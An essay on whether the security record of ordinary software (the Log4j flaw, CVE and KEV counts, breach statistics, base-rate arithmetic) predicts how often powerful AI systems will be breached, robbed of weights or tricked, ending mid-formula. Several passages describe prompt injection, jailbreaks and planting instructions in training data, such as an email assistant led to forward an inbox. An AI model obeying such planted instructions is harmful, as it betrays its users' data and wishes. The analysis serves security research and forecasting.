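# What the security record of ordinary software predicts about securing powerful AI systems

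## Vulnerabilities, patches, breaches and base rates

For decades, programmers, researchers and governments have published the flaws they found in widely used commercial software, the dates fixes came out, and some of the break-ins that followed. The most powerful AI systems are too few and too new to have a similar record. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve quickly, evidence about their risks arrives slowly, and a government that waits for proof may act too late. One way to shorten the wait is to use numbers from ordinary software as a first estimate of how often someone will break into, steal or subvert a powerful AI system. Anyone who does this needs to know how those numbers are produced, because several of them measure something other than what their names suggest.

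A *vulnerability* is a flaw in a system that lets someone do what its security rules forbid. An *exploit* is a working method or program for using a vulnerability. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A program that prints dates in the wrong order is faulty, for example, but nobody can use that fault to read another person's mail. A vulnerability can sit in a program for years before anyone uses it, as one in the logging program Log4j apparently did.

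### The life of one flaw

Log4j is a free library for the programming language Java, which means it is code that other programmers build into their own products. It keeps a program's logs, which record who signed in, what they asked for and what went wrong. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and thousands of other software packages contain it. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) is the fullest account of its most famous flaw. The review was the first inquiry by the board, which the US government set up to study major cyber incidents.

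In July 2013 a user asked the volunteers who maintained Log4j for a new feature and sent in the code for it. The feature let Log4j complete a log message by looking something up elsewhere, through a Java service called JNDI. The team reviewed the code and accepted it on 18 July. But Log4j acted on any text in a log message that had the right form, including text from outsiders. An attacker could type into a sign-in box a line naming a server the attacker controlled. When the program logged the failed sign-in, Log4j would treat the line as a look-up, contact the server and load code from it, and the code would run on the victim's machine. In the project's public notice, *CVE-2021-44228*, Goers (2021) wrote that an attacker who controls log messages "can execute arbitrary code loaded from LDAP servers". LDAP is one of the directory services that JNDI can reach.

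Nobody reported the flaw for more than eight years, although speakers at the Black Hat security conference in 2016 demonstrated how JNDI look-ups could run an attacker's code. Apache's developers told the Board that automated testing would not have caught the problem. The Board thought that a reviewer with the right experience could have seen it in 2013, but the volunteers had no such reviewer to call on. Throughout this time the flaw was a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know of or has not yet fixed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, uses the term only for flaws that attackers exploit before the maker knows of them, and calls a publicly disclosed flaw with a patch an *n-day*.

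On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed Apache a description of the flaw, with a working demonstration. The volunteers had a fix under review by 29 November and tagged a trial version of the corrected release on 6 December. They work in the open, so anybody could read the changes. On 9 December a Chinese security firm, BoundaryX, posted about the flaw on the social network WeChat and analysed the trial version. The Board thought it reasonable to guess that the firm had worked out the flaw from the fix, but could not verify this. Apache brought the release forward and published version 2.15.0 the next day, 10 December.

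The flaw got its public number, CVE-2021-44228, on the same day. A *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the public numbered list of disclosed vulnerabilities. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw's severity at 10.0, the maximum. *Apache Releases Log4j Version 2.15.0 to Address Critical RCE Vulnerability Under Exploitation* (2021), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, covered every version from the one that introduced the 2013 feature up to 2.14.1. CISA also added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities (*KEVs*), those that someone has used in real attacks.

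It is hard to say when the attacks began. *Time-to-exploit* is the time from the public disclosure of a vulnerability, or its patch, to the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. One technology company saw somebody use the Log4j flaw over two days from 1 December, so time-to-exploit would be minus eight days. But the company judged that activity consistent with testing of the Alibaba engineer's demonstration, and the Board, which examined both classified and public material, found no other confirmed use before 9 December. Without that episode, time-to-exploit is about zero, because Apache learned of reports of ongoing attacks around the time of the WeChat post. Five days after disclosure, the network company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second.

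Apache found that its first fix, version 2.15.0, left certain unusual configurations vulnerable, and by 28 December the public list included four more Log4j CVEs. Three parties had independently found one of these later flaws. Security researchers measure how often this happens with the *rediscovery rate*, or collision rate, which is the share of privately known vulnerabilities that someone else finds within a given time. It matters most to people who keep a flaw secret, for defence or attack, and want to know how long it will be before someone else finds it.

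*Patch latency* is the time between a fix becoming available and a user installing it, and some Log4j users still haven't installed the fix. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that of nearly 300 million Log4j downloads in 2025 from Maven Central, a public store of Java components, about 13%, or 40 million, still contained the flaw. Among the countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 29% in India, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025*. Sonatype sells tools to address this problem, but the figures are good evidence that old versions still circulate. They are weak evidence of how many systems are vulnerable, because a download doesn't necessarily end up on a running machine that an attacker can reach.

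In 2022 the Board called the Log4j flaw an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that it would remain in systems for perhaps a decade or longer. Apache has no list of Log4j's users. Many organisations did not know they had Log4j because it was part of another supplier's product, and they then had to wait for that supplier's update. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

### What the counts leave out

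CVE totals are the easiest of these numbers to find and probably the easiest to misread. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a numbering authority assigns each entry. The authority may be a software maker, an open-source project or a service that handles bug reports for others, and joining the scheme is voluntary. Apache numbers the flaws in its own software. The total therefore rises when more people look for flaws or more organisations report them, even if the software is no worse than before. The Log4j flaw existed for eight years before it had an entry, and the list then gained five Log4j entries in under three weeks. The list also omits flaws that attackers find and keep secret, and flaws that makers fix without telling anybody.

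Even the total number of CVEs is uncertain. In mid-November 2026, when the year's total was already double that of 2025, *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported 100,222 entries on one tally and 97,664 on another. The difference is small, but reporting effort can change the total by far more, which is a reason to check who did the reporting. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* breaks down the counts since 2020 this way.

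KEV lists are narrower, since they cover only flaws that somebody has attacked. CISA applies three tests: the flaw must have a CVE number, there must be reliable evidence of exploitation, and there must be a clear remedy. The evidence test is looser than it sounds. A failed attempt counts, and so does an attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, nor does a published demonstration. An entry therefore means that somebody tried, and leaves open whether there was one victim, or a thousand, or none. Attacks that nobody noticed cannot put a flaw on the list. Nor can attacks that the victim noticed and kept quiet about, and CISA runs a web form on which outsiders can nominate flaws it has missed. The remedy test is awkward for anyone with AI in mind, because a flaw that nobody knows how to fix may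 fail it. (CISA does accept removing a product from the network as a remedy when the maker no longer supports it.)

CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities had only 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. The security firm VulnCheck keeps a longer list, and Cornelißen reports that it puts the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit at about 1.4%. Greig reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, while disclosures rose from about 5,000 a month to nearly 11,000, which implies a share well under 0.5%. VulnCheck and Google probably count by different rules, so their figures don't contradict each other, but a forecaster's base rate will differ by a factor of at least about four depending on which one they use.

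A *breach* is a successful intrusion, usually one that exposes data. Breach counts include only those that a victim detected and somebody then disclosed, and the Log4j flaw shows how uncertain this can leave the total. The Board expected to find serious harm, but it learned of no significant attack on critical infrastructure or anyone else, and concluded that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted. Yet Dontje (2026), writing for Cisco's security research group Talos in *There's only so much code*, says that attackers exploited the flaw "to immense success". The Board's finding deserves more weight than this passing remark because the Board consulted nearly 80 organisations and individuals. Still, it conceded that many organisations collected no information on Log4j attacks, that victims mostly report by choice, and that no central record of Log4j breaches exists. Nobody can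 say how many organisations attackers breached through Log4j, even though it was one of the most closely watched flaws in the history of software.

### From a yearly rate to a forecast

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a group of comparable cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point. The group they choose is the *reference class*. Suppose researchers follow 200 software companies for five years and find a serious intrusion in 100 of the 1,000 company-years. The base rate is 10% a year, and a forecaster might give an AI developer the same 10% before considering anything specific to that developer.

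The obvious objection is that a leading AI developer is not a typical software company and perhaps belongs with defence contractors and other firms whose secrets foreign intelligence services want. Those firms may well resemble it more closely, but there are fewer of them and they publish less about their breaches. Narrowing the reference class therefore makes the cases more similar to the AI developer but leaves hardly any data. There is no formula for choosing a class, and the choice can easily affect the forecast more than everything the forecaster does afterwards.

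Turning a yearly rate into a chance over several years is the easy part. If the chance of an intrusion in a year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one intrusion is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 10% and n is 5, (0.9)^5 is about 0.59, so the chance of at least one intrusion in five years is about 41%. Adding 10% five times gives 50%, which is too high because it counts some companies more than once.

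The formula assumes that p stays the same and that the years are independent, so a company that avoided an intrusion this year faces the same risk next year as one that didn't. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for real companies. Suppose the 10% is an average over two groups of companies, half with a yearly risk of 20% and half with no risk at all. A company picked at random then has a 34% chance of an intrusion within five years, rather than 41%, because the intrusions are concentrated in the weak half. For a company known to be in the weak half, the chance is 67%. If p changes over time, say because attackers get better tools, the forecaster has to multiply together each year's chance of avoiding an intrusion.

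The same formula works for n companies in a single year, but independence is an even worse assumption there. The Log4j vulnerability exposed virtually every networked organisation at once. Shared components are one reason to expect losses to have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a few very large events make up much of the total. An average over a quiet stretch of years is then a poor guide to the future, because the event that would have dominated the average may not have happened yet.

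### What "compromise" means for an AI system

This arithmetic applies to AI only after someone defines the event being counted. "Compromise of an AI system" can mean an intrusion, a theft or successful trickery, and the software record has a different statistic for each.

An intrusion is a break-in to the computers of a company that develops or operates a model. Those are ordinary machines running ordinary software, quite possibly including Log4j. The nearest statistic is the share of comparable organisations that suffer a breach in a year, which patch latency and the KEV lists partly explain. This is the closest match between the two fields because the attacker has to get past the same defences, though the attacker's motive may be much stronger.

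Theft means the loss of model weights or research secrets. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The rate of intrusions is not a substitute for the rate of thefts, because many intruders take neither weights nor secrets, and some thieves are employees who never needed to break in. The closest statistic is the number of breaches in which someone copied confidential data, especially trade secrets. It is a poor measure because the original file stays in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and an owner who does notice may prefer not to disclose it. Patching also helps less than it does elsewhere, because it cannot recover a copied file. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that a fix also rarely removes an intruder. Under patching rules that CISA issued in June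 2026, federal agencies must look for signs of earlier intrusion whenever they fix the most dangerous flaws.

Trickery, or hostile input, requires no break-in and leaves the model's files untouched. A *jailbreak* is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. In *prompt injection*, a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against its user's wishes. For example, an assistant that summarises email might process a message telling it to forward the whole inbox, and do so. The nearest statistics are those on finding flaws (CVE totals, rediscovery rates and time-to-exploit). A jailbreak fits the definition of a vulnerability reasonably well, though most jailbreaks never receive a CVE number. One event might also be counted under two headings. If a hidden instruction gets an AI agent to hand over a password, the result is an intrusion, which a breach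 count might record without mentioning the model.

The Log4j vulnerability is similar to prompt injection. The program should have just stored text from strangers, but it carried out instructions in that text. Apache first responded by turning off the responsible look-up feature by default, and most users lost nothing by it. The makers of a language model can't do quite the same, because people want the model to act on text.

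## Four answers to whether the software record applies to AI

The Log4j flaw and prompt injection are similar faults with different remedies, so comparing them can support two forecasts. People who give more weight to the similarity will expect AI systems to follow the record of ordinary software, while those who give more weight to the difference in remedy will expect them to do worse. A third answer is that AI systems might do better than the record, because AI models can now find and fix flaws faster than people ever did. A fourth is that the record might give no usable rate, because attackers adapt to whatever defenders do.

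Hardly anyone has defended these answers as claims about base rates. The closest arguments come mostly from people writing about other questions, such as what AI companies should do or whether security research counts as science. Some of these writers stop well short of the forecast their arguments seem to support.

### The record carries over

In August 2023, CISA officials Lai and Spring wrote in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that "AI is a type of software system" and that its makers should follow the same security practices as other software makers. They complained that discussions of AI often swirl with mysticism. CISA uses "secure by design" to describe products whose makers treat the customer's security as a core requirement, from the first idea to the end of the product's life.

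Much of what they asked for would have helped with Log4j. They wanted AI developers to adopt CVE numbers and to list models and training data in a *software bill of materials*, an inventory of a product's components. Many organisations that had Log4j without knowing it lacked such an inventory. They also wanted programs that open model files to guard against code hidden in those files. According to Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023), CISA and 13 other governments extended the secure-by-design principles to makers of AI models that October. CISA's *Artificial Intelligence* page likewise treats AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, as part of established software testing.

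Turned into an argument about base rates, the position runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system is software, and it runs on ordinary computers alongside other software.
2. Attackers already know how to exploit the ordinary parts, and doing so gets them what they want.
3. While those parts remain insecure, most compromises will come through them.
4. The record of ordinary software is therefore a reasonable first estimate for AI.

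Lai and Spring state the first two steps and something close to the third. The fourth is an extrapolation. They were telling AI companies what to do and did not predict how often attackers would succeed.

*Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, a 2022 paper by Jeffrey Ladish and Lennart Heim, starts from the same similarity. Ladish worked on security at the AI developer Anthropic, and Heim worked on AI policy at the research organisation GovAI. They looked at the *attack surface*, which is everything an attacker could target. The paper that introduced the language model GPT-3 had 31 authors, and each developer on such a project has a laptop and some access to the models. The code usually runs on cloud machines, and the core of the Linux operating system alone has over 20 million lines. An attacker might get in through a malicious browser plugin or persuade a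 help desk to reset somebody's password. Companies outside AI have the same kinds of weaknesses, so their experience is relevant.

Ladish and Heim then described break-ins elsewhere, under the heading "Reference Class Failures". Pegasus, a spying tool from the firm NSO Group, took full control of iPhones without the owner clicking on anything, and cost its state buyers millions of dollars. In 2020 hackers, probably teenagers, manipulated a few Twitter employees and took over the accounts of Elon Musk and Bill Gates. Lapsus$, a group whose members may also have been teenagers, broke into the chip designer Nvidia. These cases show that both weak and strong attackers can defeat the security of rich technology companies. They don't show how often such break-ins happen, because Ladish and Heim chose notable failures and did not count comparable companies that avoided them.

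Lai and Spring argue that attacks using crafted inputs matter mainly when the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also break into the machine it runs on, with methods that have worked for years. This is their reply to the objection that models have weaknesses software patches can't fix. They partly concede the objection. They accept that someone can craft an input that makes a car misbehave on the road or hides an object from a security camera, and that such attacks differ in practice from the input errors programmers already know.

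That reply works well for intrusion and theft. It is weaker for trickery, because a stranger who can email an AI assistant may find it easier to write a misleading sentence than to break into a server. It will also become weaker as AI companies improve their ordinary security, because a larger share of successful attacks will then go through the model itself, and the software record is less useful for predicting those.

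A different objection to Ladish and Heim, which they partly raise themselves, is that a leading AI developer has to worry about governments and not just the criminals most companies face. They thought protecting a modern AI project from criminals was difficult but not extraordinarily so, while protecting it from a state's hackers was extremely difficult. One commenter on their post doubted that any company could manage the latter without a state's help. The commenter thought a truly secure company would design its own hardware and software, give no individual full control of any machine, and require more people to agree to every change than the number of moles it might have in the worst case.

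In another discussion of Ladish and Heim's post, one participant replied that an ordinary small or medium-sized technology company would fail, that extraordinary effort might succeed, and that the question was an "untested hypothesis" worth testing. In a later talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish still thought the problem could be solved but said that AI companies were "not yet there". If Ladish is right, the record of ordinary companies is more likely to understate than overstate the risk to a leading AI developer, unless the developer spends far more on defence than those companies do.

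### AI will do worse than the record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a much gloomier view in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. In it, Coral, a security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why a program that never fails in ordinary use may fail as soon as somebody attacks it.

Suppose the program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. Suppose also that 10^100 of these make the program misbehave. The chance that a random input is a bad one is then

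10^100 / 10^2400 = 1 in 10^2300

A program that received a billion random inputs a second would not receive a bad one before the end of the universe. An intelligent attacker who understands the program may still find one, because the attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Ordinary testing and ordinary use are therefore poor evidence of how the program will behave under attack. Coral adds that the search for strange inputs, which Yudkowsky calls optimisation, is what matters most, and that a human enemy is only one source of it.

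Yudkowsky distinguishes *ordinary paranoia*, which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from what he calls the deeper half of *security mindset*, which means distrusting one's own assumptions. An ordinarily paranoid programmer who fears that someone will steal the password file encrypts it and hides the key, and then perhaps hides a second key to the first. A programmer who distrusts the assumption that nobody can read the file designs the computer to store only a *one-way hash* of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled version that can be used to check a password but not to log in.

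Extra keys help less than they seem to, because an attacker who finds a way to read the disk directly may get all of them at once. Three defences that each stop 90% of attacks let through one attack in 1,000 if they fail independently, but could let through one in ten if the same trick defeats all three.

The sequel, MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is about new kinds of system. Someone building a simple internet service can look up good practice and use parts that professionals have already checked, but someone building a new kind of system has no such help, and Coral calls that "almost impossibly dangerous territory". They also can't add security at the end, because everything an attacker can reach has to be robust, along with everything those parts interact with. Coral's optimistic estimate is that this adds two years or half the development time again,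 whichever is less, and a company in a race will be reluctant to accept that delay.

Coral accepts that fixing bugs as they turn up is sensible for software that destroys nothing important when it fails. This matters for base rates because the software record comes largely from developers following that policy. Apache followed it with Log4j, and most users came to no known harm. The policy breaks down when the first serious failure is permanent, as with stolen weights, which nobody can recall. Yudkowsky was concerned about an AI system that would hurt people if it became powerful enough, and whose makers were relying on it being too weak to do so.

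Yudkowsky said little about language models, which were far less capable at the time. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan have since made a more specific case about AI agents, models that take actions as well as answer questions. Their paper *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) describes an agent as repeating a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and relying throughout on material that outsiders can tamper with. For example, an attacker might plant instructions on a web page, wait for a developer to include the page in a model's training data, and later trigger the instructions with an ordinary-looking request.

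They think the main problem is that a large language model (LLM) reads everything as one sequence of *tokens*, the small pieces into which it divides text, and nothing marks which tokens are its owner's instructions and which are a stranger's words. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, they object to each proposed remedy. If developers put special markers around untrusted text, attackers can write the markers too. Adding a second model gives attackers a second target. Wiping the agent's memory removes a planted instruction, but also everything else the agent knew about the task. "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries," they write. According to Evron's *Are AI Agents Compromised By Design?*, they conclude that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three.

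Ladish and Heim treat today's AI companies much like other companies, but they add two more premises that make them pessimistic about the most advanced systems. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to be opaque to its own engineers, so nobody could review it as an experienced programmer might have reviewed the Log4j feature in 2013. They also think states will pursue it based on what they believe AI is worth, whether or not they are right. A forecaster who combined all these premises might treat the rates for ordinary software as a minimum, but none of these authors combines them or quantifies how much worse AI would be.

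A sceptic can answer that the software record already includes intelligent attackers. Most of the dialogue's examples come from ordinary computing, where operating systems and browsers have been subject to optimisation for decades, so the measured rates reflect whatever effect it has. Yudkowsky anticipates a related objection. Amber has invested in a company that makes trading drones, and she expects its boss to say that building drones has nothing to do with building secure operating systems. Coral replies that the same problem may arise wherever a complex system must stay reliable under strong optimisation, and that the drone company is worse placed because it has no established practices to copy.

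The novelty of AI is a fair reason to expect worse than average security at first, but a weaker reason to expect it permanently, since new fields acquire good practices, sometimes quickly. The claim that models cannot separate instructions from other text is a more lasting reason, though it applies mainly to attacks that trick the model.

The sequel also offers a useful way to adjust a base rate, which is to measure improvement in odds rather than percentage points, as Coral does. Good advice might multiply the drone company's odds of success by five, from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 200,000, and nobody would notice the difference. For a project with a 15% chance of success, the same fivefold improvement changes the odds from 15 to 85 to 75 to 85, a chance of about 47%. A forecaster who thinks AI companies are worse off than other software companies can similarly multiply the odds of a breach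 by some factor, though that factor is still a guess.

### AI will do better than the record

Schneier and Raghavan are more hopeful about ordinary code, because AI models have become very good at finding its flaws. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The company did not make the model generally available. It gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

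Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains the reasoning. Many flaws survive for years, as Log4j's did, because few people have the skill to find them. AI models have now made that skill much easier to obtain. Attackers can use it, but so can defenders, both to repair existing software and to write new software with far fewer flaws. Anthropic argues that defenders can gain "a durable advantage" if they get the models first and act quickly. The company offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups, including $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

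Anthropic was writing about the software behind banks, hospitals and power grids. It did not claim that AI companies would suffer fewer breaches, or that AI models would become harder to trick. The conclusion that AI will do better than the software record also assumes that AI companies depend on much the same software as everybody else. This argument is quite plausible for intrusions, since Mythos Preview found flaws, now fixed, in the Linux code that Ladish and Heim gave as an example of attack surface. It barely applies to jailbreaks, because a model's willingness to follow a bad instruction isn't a faulty line of code that another model can rewrite.

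Anthropic accepts that models like this will spread, possibly to people who won't use them safely. Its answer is to let defenders start early, and Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the programme as giving them "a head start". But in the April announcement, Anthropic expected AI capabilities to advance substantially within months and thought that the work of defending the world's software might take years. A head start of months would help defenders who can finish in that time much more than those who can't.

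The advantage will depend on who can install fixes quickly. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) think that defence will win "eventually, probably", especially for phones, browsers and the big internet services, which are easy to patch. Cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems are harder to patch, and they foresee perhaps a few years of constant hacking before things settle. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* warns more generally that organisations frequently fail to use the good practices they already have, let alone whatever AI will offer. A leading AI developer probably has more in common with a big internet service than with an electricity company, so it should gain earlier than most, though its suppliers may not.

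Anthropic, which was making the argument, also had a commercial interest in it. Schneier (2026), in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, called the announcement "very much a PR play", and Anthropic sells the model to participants once their free credits run out. That is a reason to look for independent evidence about the flaws, which has been accumulating. By November, Schneier (2026), in *AI Vulnerability Finding*, agreed with someone astonished by the number of critical flaws found in a single month: "It is a new world out there." This weakens the case for expecting the old record to carry over, whether attackers or defenders benefit, because the old rates predate the change.

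### No usable rate exists

The most radical answer is that security never had stable rates. Part of the support for it comes from *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley. He begins by pointing out that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but no observation can prove a system is secure, because an attack may still come.

Herley makes this precise with sets. Let Y be the set of systems that will avoid a bad outcome. People can observe that a system is outside Y by watching it fail, but they can never observe that a system is in Y. The rule "a system must have feature X to be secure" means that every member of Y has X. To refute it, someone would have to find a member of Y without X, but nobody can confirm that any system is in Y, so no possible evidence counts against the rule. One successful attack on a system with X, however, would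 refute the claim that X is *enough* for security.

As a result, Herley argues, security advice piles up, because people find reasons to add precautions when new attacks appear but never find a reason to drop one. Using a different password for every account is enough to stop a breach of one account from spreading to the others, so people treat it as necessary. With 100 accounts and reasonably strong passwords, this means remembering 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 decimal places of pi.

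A reader commenting on Schneier (2016), *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, objected that security is a matter of degree, so the real question is whether a measure makes things better. Herley's paper has an answer to this. Suppose that people who adopt a measure suffer as many attacks as people who don't. A defender of the measure can say that it is a back-up, like the lifeboats on a ship that hasn't sunk, that attackers were using an easier route for the time being, or that the attack is too rare for the study to detect a difference. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to detect one. No result will count against the measure unless somebody says in advance under what conditions it should make a visible difference.

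The rest of the support comes from attackers' ability to adapt. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, a 2017 survey by Herley and van Oorschot, quotes several people who doubt that security can have lasting laws. The security specialist Dan Geer singles out security's "sentient opponents". Attackers can invent new methods when defenses improve, whereas storms don't change in response to stronger bridges. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that cybersecurity has no fundamental laws like those of physics, because people built the whole environment and keep changing it.

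Applied to AI, the argument would be that a past rate is a guide to the future only if its causes persist. In security, the rate depends largely on which targets and methods attackers choose, and those choices depend on how well defenders protect each target and what it is worth. AI is changing both. If model weights were not worth much for most of a decade, the fact that hardly anyone stole them would be weak evidence about the next decade.

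This is a serious problem for long-range forecasts, but Herley doesn't go so far as to conclude that no usable rate exists. Herley's result about predictions applies "unless an interval is specified", and a base rate specifies one. Next year's events can count against a forecast that 10% of leading AI developers will suffer an intrusion that year. Herley also says that probabilities are very useful in practice if one assumes that attackers have realistic limits on their knowledge and budgets.

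Testing such a forecast could still take a long time. Watching five leading developers for three years would give 15 company-years of data. Assuming they would notice and disclose any intrusion, the chance of seeing none is 0.9^15, or about 21%, if the true rate is 10% a year, and 0.98^15, or about 74%, if it is 2%. Three years without an intrusion would therefore favour the lower rate by a factor of about 3.6, which is useful but far too little to rule out the higher one. Forecasters turn to ordinary software companies because there are so many more of them.

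The best objection to giving up comes from Herley and van Oorschot themselves, who reject the idea that security is too special for normal scientific methods. They point out that unscientific fields commonly claim to be unique. Biologists study pathogens that evolve, and they have few universal laws to work with. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) makes the related proposal that researchers treat a security claim like a scientific theory and revise it whenever someone finds a counterexample.

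One possible reply, drawn from Geer's remarks, is that truths in security may not last long enough for anyone to explore them fully. That seems right about some things, such as which flaws attackers favour this year. But a rate that holds for only two years can still support a one-year forecast, so it makes sense to prefer recent data and keep forecasts short.

Refusing to use a base rate doesn't remove the need for a judgement either. Herley notes that critics fault risk analysis for lacking probability estimates for many attacks, and that people who avoid such estimates end up making subjective assessments of plausibility anyway. Software statistics have many faults, but they are at least based on counts. The alternative is to rely on expert judgement, as Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) do in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks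 from AI, and for 18 of these risks the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years above 10%, assuming business as usual. The researchers say these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated against real-world frequencies.

### Where the evidence could decide

These positions are partly compatible because an AI system can be compromised in different ways. Schneier and Raghavan can consistently distrust agents that read strangers' text while expecting phones and browsers to become safer. A forecaster could use ordinary software rates for intrusions at AI companies, expect higher rates for attacks that trick the AI, and be very unsure about theft by states. But the positions do conflict on several matters of fact.

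Anthropic's hope of a lasting advantage depends on whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws and programmers add few new ones, a burst of AI-assisted searching could make it permanently much safer. If the supply is practically endless, defenders will have to keep searching just to keep up, and attackers with similar models will keep finding flaws that the defenders missed. Even a limited supply doesn't help much if fixes aren't installed, so it also matters how quickly defenders patch flaws compared with how quickly attackers exploit them.

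Breach rates over time are the best test of whether usable rates exist. If the share of comparable organisations that suffer a breach each year has stayed within a fairly narrow range over the past two decades, even though attackers, defences and software have all changed enormously, then adaptation on both sides has roughly cancelled out, and a forecaster can reasonably expect that to continue for a while. If the share has varied widely, Geer's pessimism looks more justified.

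Past thefts from AI developers can help test Lai and Spring's claim that the ordinary parts of a system are the ones to worry about. Thefts that relied on stolen passwords, careless suppliers or disloyal employees would support the claim. Thefts that worked only because the target was an AI model, or that only a state could have carried out, would suggest that the software record leaves out a large part of the risk.

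The case for expecting worse depends most on whether anyone can repair a trained model the way programmers repair code. Programmers have dealt with injected commands before, notably in databases, by keeping instructions and data apart. If developers find an equivalent for language models, trickery will start to look like an ordinary class of vulnerability, with lasting fixes and measurable patch latency. If they can't, each fix will cover only the attacks its makers anticipated, and patching statistics will have no real counterpart for the model itself.

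## Does finding flaws use them up?

A program has a fixed number of flaws when it is released. Each fix leaves one fewer to find, so discovery must eventually slow. A forecaster needs to know whether that slowdown is three years away or three hundred. If it is near, discovery will soon fall below the rates in the software record. If not, those rates will persist, or rise as more people look.

### One attacker and a million bugs

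Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) uses an invented example to explain why attackers have the advantage. Suppose a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and a tester needs a billion hours on average to find any particular one. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer. He has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian defends the computer. He has the program's source code, dozens of people with doctorates and help from allied governments, which together amount to ten million hours of testing a year.

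In any one hour, the chance that a tester finds a given bug is 1 in 10^9. The chance that the bug stays hidden for T hours is (1 − 1/10^9)^T, which is almost exactly exp(−T/10^9). The share of bugs found after T hours is therefore

1 − exp(−T/10^9)

For Brian, T is 10^7 hours, so he finds about 1% of the bugs, or 10,000. Paddy expects to find one bug in his 1,000 hours. Although Brian tests for ten thousand times as long, there is only a 1% chance that he has found the bug Paddy uses. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his own inputs give the lower figures.) In Anderson's account, Brian also sends Microsoft so many bug reports that the company stops reading them.

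Machines could change this by raising T. Brian finds 90% of the bugs when exp(−T/10^9) falls to 0.1, which takes 10^9 × ln 10, or about 2.3 billion hours. That is 230 times his yearly effort, and finding 99% would take 460 times. No government could have hired that many testers in 2001, but anyone can run a search program on as many computers as they will pay for.

Paddy can use the same program, though. Suppose it multiplies both men's hours by the same factor, and that Brian fixes everything he finds:

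| Speed-up for both | Share of bugs Brian finds in a year | Bugs Paddy finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 63% | 100 | 37 |
| 230 | 90% | 230 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 99.995% | 1,000 | fewer than 0.1 |

Paddy does best when the speed-up is a factor of 100, and he ends up worse off than he started only when it passes about 650. So even in this very simple model, better search for everybody could make software more dangerous for a while before making it safe.

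Anderson considered several ways Brian's position might improve. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 volunteers, but that is still far less help than Brian needs. One change, such as a better compiler, might remove a large group of bugs at once. The makers might also shrink the part of the system that has to be secure until testers can find every bug in it, but Anderson doubted that companies would do this, because it makes work harder for the developers they want to attract.

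### When some bugs are easier to find

The example's weakest assumption is that all bugs are equally well hidden. In 1999 Brady, Anderson and Ball, in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, had already worked out what happens without it. They gave each bug its own rate of discovery, E, so that it survives t tests with a chance of exp(−Et). For a single bug, this is the same formula as before. But for a large program whose bugs have very different rates, they showed that the chance of the next test failing falls only as

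k/t

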